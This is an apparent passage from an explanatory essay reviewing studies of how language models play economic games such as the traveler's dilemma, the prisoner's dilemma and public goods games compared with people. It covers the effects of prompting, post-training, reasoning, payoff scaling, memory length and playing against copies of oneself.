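The best evidence that a model can behave like people comes from Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*. They repeated, with language models, an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played 121 different one-round games.

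In every game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T points and the cooperator gets S. The researchers varied T from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10, so some games are prisoner's dilemmas, while in others cooperation is the best choice.

The next table compares people's cooperation rates with those of three small open models and with the equilibrium prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model or predicted rates rose and fell across the games exactly in proportion to people's. The last column shows the typical difference from the human rate in a single game, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference.

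| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical difference from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 31 points |

The equilibrium prediction is closer to people's overall average than Llama's choices are, but Llama's choices are much better at predicting how people respond to the payoffs. Like people, Llama cooperated most when a lone cooperator would get at least as much as a lone defector. Qwen's choices were closer to the equilibrium prediction than to people's choices, and their correlation with that prediction was 0.93.

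Llama's success depended on careful prompting and filtering. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked it only for the letter of its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. To get the result in the table, they had Llama reason through guided steps. They then used Qwen to discard answers with faulty logic and extract the choice from the rest. They had also repeatedly revised the instructions to correct misunderstandings, for example by stating that the aim was not to beat the other player.

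These steps make the match harder to interpret. Some of the people in Barcelona presumably misunderstood the game or reasoned badly too, and nobody discarded their answers for that. Llama was also the best match of three models, so its score probably overestimates how well a model chosen in advance would match people. Cera Palatsi and colleagues also simulated 320 further games that people had not played and publicly registered a plan to test the predictions with human participants, which would be a fairer test.

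A model could also reproduce people's average choice in every game, and so their response to payoffs, without reproducing the variety among them. When the original researchers sorted the Barcelona players into types, about 30 percent avoided falling behind the other player, 21 percent guarded against the worst outcome, 20 percent aimed for the best one, 17 percent always cooperated, and the rest followed no clear rule.

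Llama's resemblance to people doesn't carry over to the beauty contest. Its average guess of 35.7 in the two-thirds version was closer to people's than those of the other four models. But when the winning fraction fell to one-half, people's average fell by almost 10, while Llama's rose by more than 6. The averages for Claude and both versions of GPT-4o fell, as people's did. Gemini's rose slightly, but the change could easily be due to chance.

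Most of the models in the beauty contest also adjusted their guesses to their opponents. People's average guess was about 10 lower among game theory audiences than among first-year economics students. Gemini's guesses fell by about as much, while those of Claude and both GPT-4o models fell by 15 to 19, and Llama's fell by only 4. Three of the models guessed higher when the prompt described the opponents as sad, although sadness had not significantly changed how people played.

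Gao and colleagues tested two changes to the rules of the 11–20 game. One let a player who asked for 20 collect the bonus if the other player asked for 11, which makes 20 a more attractive starting point. People then asked for 19 more often and reasoned fewer steps overall. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their requests, and GPT-3.5 moved toward 12.

The other change fixed the cost of asking for less than 20, so that a lower request was no riskier than a higher one. Requests from people, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus hardly changed. But the two models had also not responded to the change that did affect people, so an experimenter who tested only the fixed-cost version would have wrongly concluded that they respond to changes in the game as people do.

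Models' behavior also changed when the payoffs stayed the same. GPT-4 reasoned fewer steps when Gao and colleagues gave it the instructions in Chinese instead of English. The description of a game can affect people too, but this means that a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

Two variants are too few to establish how people or models respond to incentives in general. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) uses human choices from hundreds of versions of the 11–20 game, which differ in the permitted requests, the size of the bonus and the rule for earning it. The data are well suited to testing whether a model's requests shift with the payoffs as people's do, but because almost everyone made only one choice in one version, they can't show how any one person would have responded to different payoffs.

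### Repeated play and the last round

In a repeated game, a player's incentives also depend on what the other has done and how many rounds remain. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but poorly in those that require coordination. One of these was the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. People can solve this by taking turns, but GPT-4 failed to do so.

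Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. The models showed some human habits, such as changing their move according to the last result and cooperating more when they might play the same opponent again. But they applied these habits more rigidly than people did and adapted less when the game changed.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round gives a sharper test. A selfish player defects in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. If both players expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same argument works back to the first round. This backward induction resembles the reasoning that lowers Lucy and Pete's claims from 100 to 2. People follow it only partway, and still cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round.

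Affonso told models that they would play ten rounds. The table shows how often some of them cooperated in the first round and in the last two.

| Player | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

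All of these models except GPT-5 Nano played each combination of game and opponent only once. Even so, the difference between Opus 4.6, whose last-round rate corresponds to about 41 of 72 games, and Gemini 3 Pro, whose rate corresponds to none of 61, is too large to be due to chance. The comparison with people is rougher, because the human figure comes from prisoner's dilemmas between people, while Affonso's figures combine several kinds of cooperation game played against programs.

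Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection is not a sign of limited reasoning. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Against an opponent that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. That earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating in all ten rounds and 14 for defecting in all ten.

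Opus 4.6 gives up 2 points if it cooperates with tit-for-tat to the end, much as a traveler gives up a dollar by matching a claim of 100 instead of undercutting it. In the traveler's dilemma, a high claim may reflect a belief about the other player. Such a belief can't explain cooperation in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting scores more whatever the other player does. The remaining explanations are error and a preference for cooperating. Affonso favors a preference for cooperating, partly because the Claude models mention fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning, but accepts that the models may not have applied backward induction.

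Neither model's average matches the human average. GPT-5 Nano defected constantly, which is the strategy backward induction gives for two equally selfish players. But it also defected 98 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, so it may have been defecting by default instead of reasoning backward from the last round.

Teo's smaller models showed almost no last-round defection. In the public goods game, four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decided how many to put in the pot. Every token in the pot paid each player 0.4 tokens, so contributing one helped the group but cost the contributor 0.6 tokens.

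People in this game started by contributing about half of their tokens, then gave about 0.9 fewer each round. Qwen's average contributions instead rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed its usual amount even when the prompt identified the last round. There was an exception at one temperature, which Teo treats as noise.

Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than these. Gemini 3 Pro's play fits this, but Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mostly kept cooperating, though they are also far more capable than Qwen 2.5. Capability may be necessary for last-round defection, but it evidently isn't enough.

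The largest Qwen model did contribute 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the prompt described a game with no fixed end than when it gave a fixed number of rounds. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a response suited to the general type of game and then sticks to it, without working out what each round requires.

The same model's contributions over ten rounds were not close to people's, but in another of Teo's tests it responded to other players much as many people do. When the prompt stated the others' average contribution, the model raised its own by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token in that average.

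The makeup of the groups may explain part of that difference. Human groups often include someone who contributes little, and the others cut back in response. When four copies of a model all contribute the same amount, there is no low contributor to respond to. Researchers could test this by replacing one copy with a program that never contributes. If the other three still didn't reduce their contributions, Teo's conclusion would be much stronger.

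## Where does the comparison with human bounded rationality fail?

A student who plays the traveler's dilemma in a laboratory usually has to work out what to claim, but a language model may be able to recall an answer, because its training text almost certainly contains the game, the argument for claiming 2 and several accounts of what people actually claim. If the model does recall its answer, that answer shows little about how well it reasons.

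Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, builds a general hypothesis on this difference. Teo describes a person's choice in a game as

choice = classical solution + δ,

where δ is the departure that limited computation produces. In well-known games, language models should have a δ of about zero, because they retrieve the solution from their training text and never run into the limits that people do. In unfamiliar games they have to compute, so they should depart from the classical solution too, but in a different pattern from people.

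If this hypothesis is right, a model that recognizes the traveler's dilemma will claim 2 whatever the bonus, and may claim something else if an experimenter disguises the game. Some earlier results fit this hypothesis. Many models can recite the instructions for the beauty contest, and most models guess closer to equilibrium in that game than people do. Models can almost never recite the instructions for the 11–20 game, and most advanced models were further from equilibrium than people when they played it.

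The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the field, is a harder test. Every textbook gives the same solution, which is to defect. Yet in one of the earlier studies in Teo's table, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time in a single round, compared with 37 percent for people, so the model's δ was larger.

Teo allows the classical solution to be something other than Nash equilibrium when that equilibrium is an implausible description of behavior, and names level-k reasoning and quantal response equilibrium as substitutes. Neither can explain a cooperation rate of 65 percent. A level-1 player defects, and in any logit equilibrium players defect more often than they cooperate, because defecting always gives a higher payoff.

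A weaker version of the hypothesis, that models retrieve their answers, may well be true. But human writing contains advice about fairness and reports of experiments as well as worked solutions. For the traveler's dilemma, it also contains Basu's remark that he would claim something like 95. We can't predict from retrieval alone which of these a model will reproduce, so either a high or a low claim may come from memory.

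### Training on something other than human behavior

If language models pick up human habits from text, base models should have the most, since developers train them only to predict what people wrote. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each response.

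Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Instruction tuning worsened the fit by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and training for reasoning worsened it by 0.14. These effects are small but growing. In the Qwen family, the average drop in fit from instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

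Less varied answers may partly explain why post-trained models fit varied human behavior worse, but they can't be the whole explanation. Less variety alone wouldn't change how often a model's most likely answer matches people's, but Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often after post-training. Further training doesn't always worsen the fit. Centaur, a model trained further on human choices, predicted people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations, even on tasks outside its training data.

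*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers and found an exception in strategic games. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 usable comparisons. In two-option games played once, the post-trained model predicted better in 57 of 71. Within the bargaining game, post-trained models predicted better in the first round, and base models did so from the second round on.

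Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that post-training pulls a model's predictions toward what people ought to do, which makes them more accurate only where people roughly do it. In the one-round games, people's choices correlated with equilibrium play at 0.62. The traveler's dilemma is also a textbook game that people can play once, but their claims are far from the equilibrium when the bonus is small. If this explanation is right, post-trained models should predict people's claims well when the bonus is large and badly when it is small.

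Both studies measure how well a model predicts people, not how it plays. A model that predicted human claims perfectly could use that knowledge to undercut them. In *CoopShift*, post-training raised traveler's dilemma claims in most model families, so it doesn't always move a model's own play toward equilibrium.

### Better calculation or a different goal?

Training for reasoning often makes models less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models, one in each pair with built-in reasoning and one without, in games played once. In the public goods game, four players can each contribute to a pot that the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials.

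| Models (without and with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with | Public goods, without | Public goods, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the same with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

A difference in goals explains the exceptions in the table more easily than a mistake that reasoning corrects. DeepSeek-V3 defected without built-in reasoning, and Claude reasoned at length and still cooperated. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma also takes very little calculation, so models without reasoning are unlikely to be cooperating by mistake.

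Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o break its decision in the public goods game into steps. Its cooperation rate fell from 96 percent with one step to 33 percent with fifteen. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. A step like that sets a goal as well as adding calculation, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

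In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately left the goal out of their prompts. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, and each copy received 20 tokens per round. Before contributing, each copy chose between a group whose members could punish or reward one another and a group without sanctions. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

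In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama also mentioned its own payoff, but thought that contributing everything would increase it. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and then shared among the group, so with all seven players in one group, a player got back only 0.23 of each token contributed. Contributing everything could raise Llama's payoff only if it earned enough rewards, avoided enough punishment or encouraged others to give more. Llama mentioned rewards and punishments only as a possible extra benefit, so some of its cooperation may have come from poor arithmetic. Goals seem to explain more of the difference between models, but calculation probably matters too.

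Llama matched the human average but did not behave quite like people. The people in the original experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment gave more rewards than punishments.

A model that cooperates less in these games won't necessarily make low claims in the traveler's dilemma, where a selfish player who expects people to claim 98 should claim 97. A reasoning model that claimed 2 against such people would be miscalculating or repeating the textbook answer.

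Reasoning may even affect models and people in similar ways. Li and Shirado took their title from an experiment in which people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate, though researchers still dispute how to interpret that result. The models in Li and Shirado's table also date from 2024 and early 2025, and Affonso found large differences in cooperation between later versions from the same developers.

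### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves a game's equilibria and best responses unchanged. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether this scaling also leaves models' behavior unchanged. Each of five models played against itself in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma framed as a criminal interrogation, with payoffs stated as penalties to minimize. In the basic version, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the other player 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

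| Model | Lowest cooperation rate across the ten scales | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |

In all five models, the changes are too large to be due to chance. Most of them happened between the smallest numbers and the basic version. As the numbers grew, Grok and GPT cooperated more, Qwen cooperated slightly less, and Claude's cooperation rate fell and then recovered.

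Han and colleagues contrast this with studies of people, in which larger stakes usually have modest effects that run in one direction within a game and are clearest when the stakes are large relative to income. The two cases aren't quite comparable, because a student whose payoffs rise a thousandfold has good reason to think harder, while a model receives nothing and only the digits in its prompt change. A closer human equivalent would be to state the same sum in dollars to some people and in cents to others.

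Quantal response equilibrium can't easily account for these results. With a fixed precision, players should defect more often as the payoffs grow, but Grok and GPT defected less often.

Each player's prompt included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and these instructions sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, but Qwen and Grok cooperated more when called selfish at every scale.

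Some models may have read the penalties as rewards. If the numbers were rewards, a selfish player would score higher by choosing what the researchers count as cooperation, whatever the other player did, and two cooperative players would do best if both chose what the researchers count as defection. Misreading the numbers would therefore produce this reversal. The Arabic and Chinese prompts made the mistake easier because they described penalties and then told the model to maximize its reward. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by stating the payoffs as gains.

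Han and colleagues offer four explanations for the effect of scale, which could all be partly true. First, the story and the character instructions stay the same while the numbers grow, so their weight relative to the numbers may change. Second, fractions are rarer in text, and models split them into tokens differently from whole numbers. Third, later training by developers may have affected how the models respond. Fourth, models may have learned a distorted version of how people react to stakes.

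The units could cause errors in any comparison between models and people. Basu's travelers claim from $2 to $100, while the students in the 1999 experiment claimed from 80 to 200 cents. An experimenter who tests a model on only one of these versions could mistake a response to the digits for a response to the bonus.

### A complete record of the past

People forget most of what happens in a long game, while a language model can have every round in its context. *The Memory Curse* tested how this affects cooperation by having copies of seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the models that each round had a 99 percent chance of leading to another, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. The table gives the percentage of choices in the traveler's dilemma that were cooperative, meaning that the model made the highest claim.

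| Model | No past rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 35 | 99 | 97 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 93 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26 | 89 | 35 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19 | 70 | 51 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 | 42 | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 25 | 22 | 17 |

Every model claimed high more often with two visible rounds than with none, as one would expect if players reward and punish each other's past claims. With 80 visible rounds, five of the seven models claimed high less often than with two. The researchers ran each setting only three times, and the results sometimes varied widely between runs. With 40 visible rounds, for example, GPT-OSS-120B claimed high 34 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points.

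The content of the record of past rounds seems to matter more than its length, although long prompts can confuse models. In a trust game with 80 visible rounds, the researchers replaced all but the last two with invented records of cooperation. All five models they tested then cooperated substantially more, even though the prompt was just as long. This also counts against Teo's prediction that past rounds influence people's choices in repeated games but not language models'.

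Reasoning sometimes made the problem worse. In the game where reasoning had the worst effect on Llama-3.3-70B, with 80 past rounds visible, the model always cooperated when it answered directly but only 7 percent of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. The written reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, taken from a public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its rate of high claims in the traveler's dilemma rose from 17 to 96 percent. They suggest it had learned to look ahead, but it may just have learned to cooperate, since 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation.

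*The Memory Curse* cites a 2021 experiment in which people also cooperated less when they had access to a very long history. People normally remember past rounds only roughly, which makes it easier to forgive an old offense. This limit may therefore help people cooperate, and a model given the whole transcript doesn't have it.

### Two copies of one program

An AI agent could easily play against an exact copy of itself, which no person ever does. Suppose an AI agent takes Lucy's place, and a copy of it, with the same instructions and information, takes Pete's. If the program contains no randomness, the two will make the same claim. Only 99 outcomes are then possible, from both claiming 2 to both claiming 100. Neither player gains or loses the bonus when the claims match, so each receives what it claims, and the best outcome is for both to claim 100.

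Always claiming $100 is still best when the copies can randomize, whatever the size of the bonus. If both draw their claims independently from the same set of probabilities, each wins the bonus as often as it loses it, so each expects to earn the average of the lower claim. For example, if each is equally likely to claim $99 or $100, that average is $99.25, which is less than the $100 each would earn by always claiming $100.

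Whether playing against a copy of itself gives the agent a reason to claim 100 depends on what it should hold fixed while it decides. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the agent would be happiest to learn it had chosen. If the agent claims 100, it learns that its copy has also claimed 100, and it earns $100. If it claims 99, it earns $99 for the same reason, so the theory recommends claiming 100.

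Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action only by its effects. The agent's copy is in another room, so nothing the agent writes can affect the copy's claim. Since 99 weakly dominates 100, the agent should not claim 100. But if it settles on 99, it knows its copy has too, which makes 98 the better claim. The same reasoning applies to every claim above 2, so the agent can settle only on 2.

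An evidential theorist will point out that two evidential agents earn $100 each, while two causal agents earn only $2 each. The causal theorist replies that each evidential agent could have earned a dollar more, and that the causal agents were unlucky in their opponents. The original argument for claiming $2 required players to have ninety-seven layers of certainty about each other's rationality. A causal agent that knows it is playing a copy of itself can conclude that it should claim $2 without any of those layers. If an evidential agent knows the same thing, the argument no longer applies to it.

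The disagreement matters less if the copy is imperfect. Suppose the other program makes the same claim as the agent with probability q and otherwise claims 100. An evidential agent will claim 100 instead of 99 only if q is above 1 − 1/R. This threshold is 50 percent when the bonus R is 2 and 95 percent when it is 20, so the size of the bonus matters again.

A designer who has to install one program in both seats can avoid the dispute because the decision affects both copies. Even by causal standards, the designer should make the program claim 100. Cooperation is harder to achieve when each player has a different designer, since either could install a program that undercuts. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied agents that see a single number measuring how similar they are. They proved that this number can support the same cooperative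 outcomes as letting agents read each other's full code, and showed that simple learning methods can find such cooperation.

In the traveler's dilemma, both designers could install a program that claims 100 when the number shows that the other program is the same, and 2 otherwise. If one designer secretly changes the 100 to 99 and the change goes undetected, that program earns 99 plus the bonus, R. If the number shows the change, both programs claim 2. Assuming that identical programs are never mistaken for different ones, cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection is at least (R − 1)/(97 + R), which is about 1 percent when the bonus is 2 and 16 percent when it is 20.

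Language models that play copies of themselves don't always make high claims. In *The Memory Curse*, when the models could see no past rounds, copies of GPT-OSS-120B made the highest claim 2 percent of the time, while copies of Llama-3.3-70B made it 96 percent of the time. The evidential argument could affect a model's claim only if the model knew it was playing a copy and treated that as relevant.

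### People who play against machines

In the human experiments, people guessed what other people would do, and their guesses may change when the opponent is a machine. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-person version of the two-thirds beauty contest for a prize of £3, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

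The students' guesses averaged 29 against people and 23 against the language models, and the share who guessed 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4 to 15 percent. But every student played the models last, after more practice. In one of the four sessions, students also played this version of the contest against people before any other game. Without that session, the difference between the averages falls to about 4 and is no longer statistically significant. The rise in guesses of 0 remains about as large, but it is not significant at the 5 percent level either.

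Both language models, versions from 2023, had guessed 50. The students who expected them to be highly rational were wrong but lost nothing, because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. The same mistake could be expensive in the traveler's dilemma. A person who claims $2 because she expects a machine to do so earns $4 if the machine claims $97, when she could have earned $98.

The students' reasons make it hard to predict whether claims in the traveler's dilemma would rise or fall. Of the 11 who guessed 0 against the models, six mentioned the models' ability to reason, and four said they expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 and sharing the prize. Both beliefs led to the same guess in the beauty contest. In the traveler's dilemma, a person who expects a machine to follow the equilibrium argument should claim 2, but one who expects it to cooperate should claim 99.

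This experiment took place in April 2024, and people's beliefs have probably changed since then. People may therefore play differently against an agent than they did in the games between humans that it learned from.

### What does carry over

Machines, like people, have finite computing power. Teo accepts this even for reasoning models, which have limited computing time and can handle only so much text. In the traveler's dilemma, this limit rarely matters once a machine has a forecast of its opponent's claim, because it can easily calculate the best claim in response. The limit matters more when the machine makes the forecast, because predicting an opponent may mean working out how that opponent predicts the machine.

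Uncertainty about the other player is the part of the comparison that applies best to AI agents. Whether a higher claim pays depends on the bonus and on how predictable the other player is, not on human psychology. This is true for any agent that wants money and doesn't know what the other will claim, however much computing power it has. A program may avoid this uncertainty if it plays a known copy of itself or can read its opponent's code, but not if it plays a stranger.

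Errors should also be rarer when they cost more, at least within a single game. A program that learns from noisy payoffs will need far more rounds to detect a loss of a few cents than a loss of several dollars. But Han and colleagues' results show that bigger numbers alone don't make language models more careful. So we can't use a precision estimated from people, such as the 0.12 from the 1999 experiment, to predict how often a model will make a given error.
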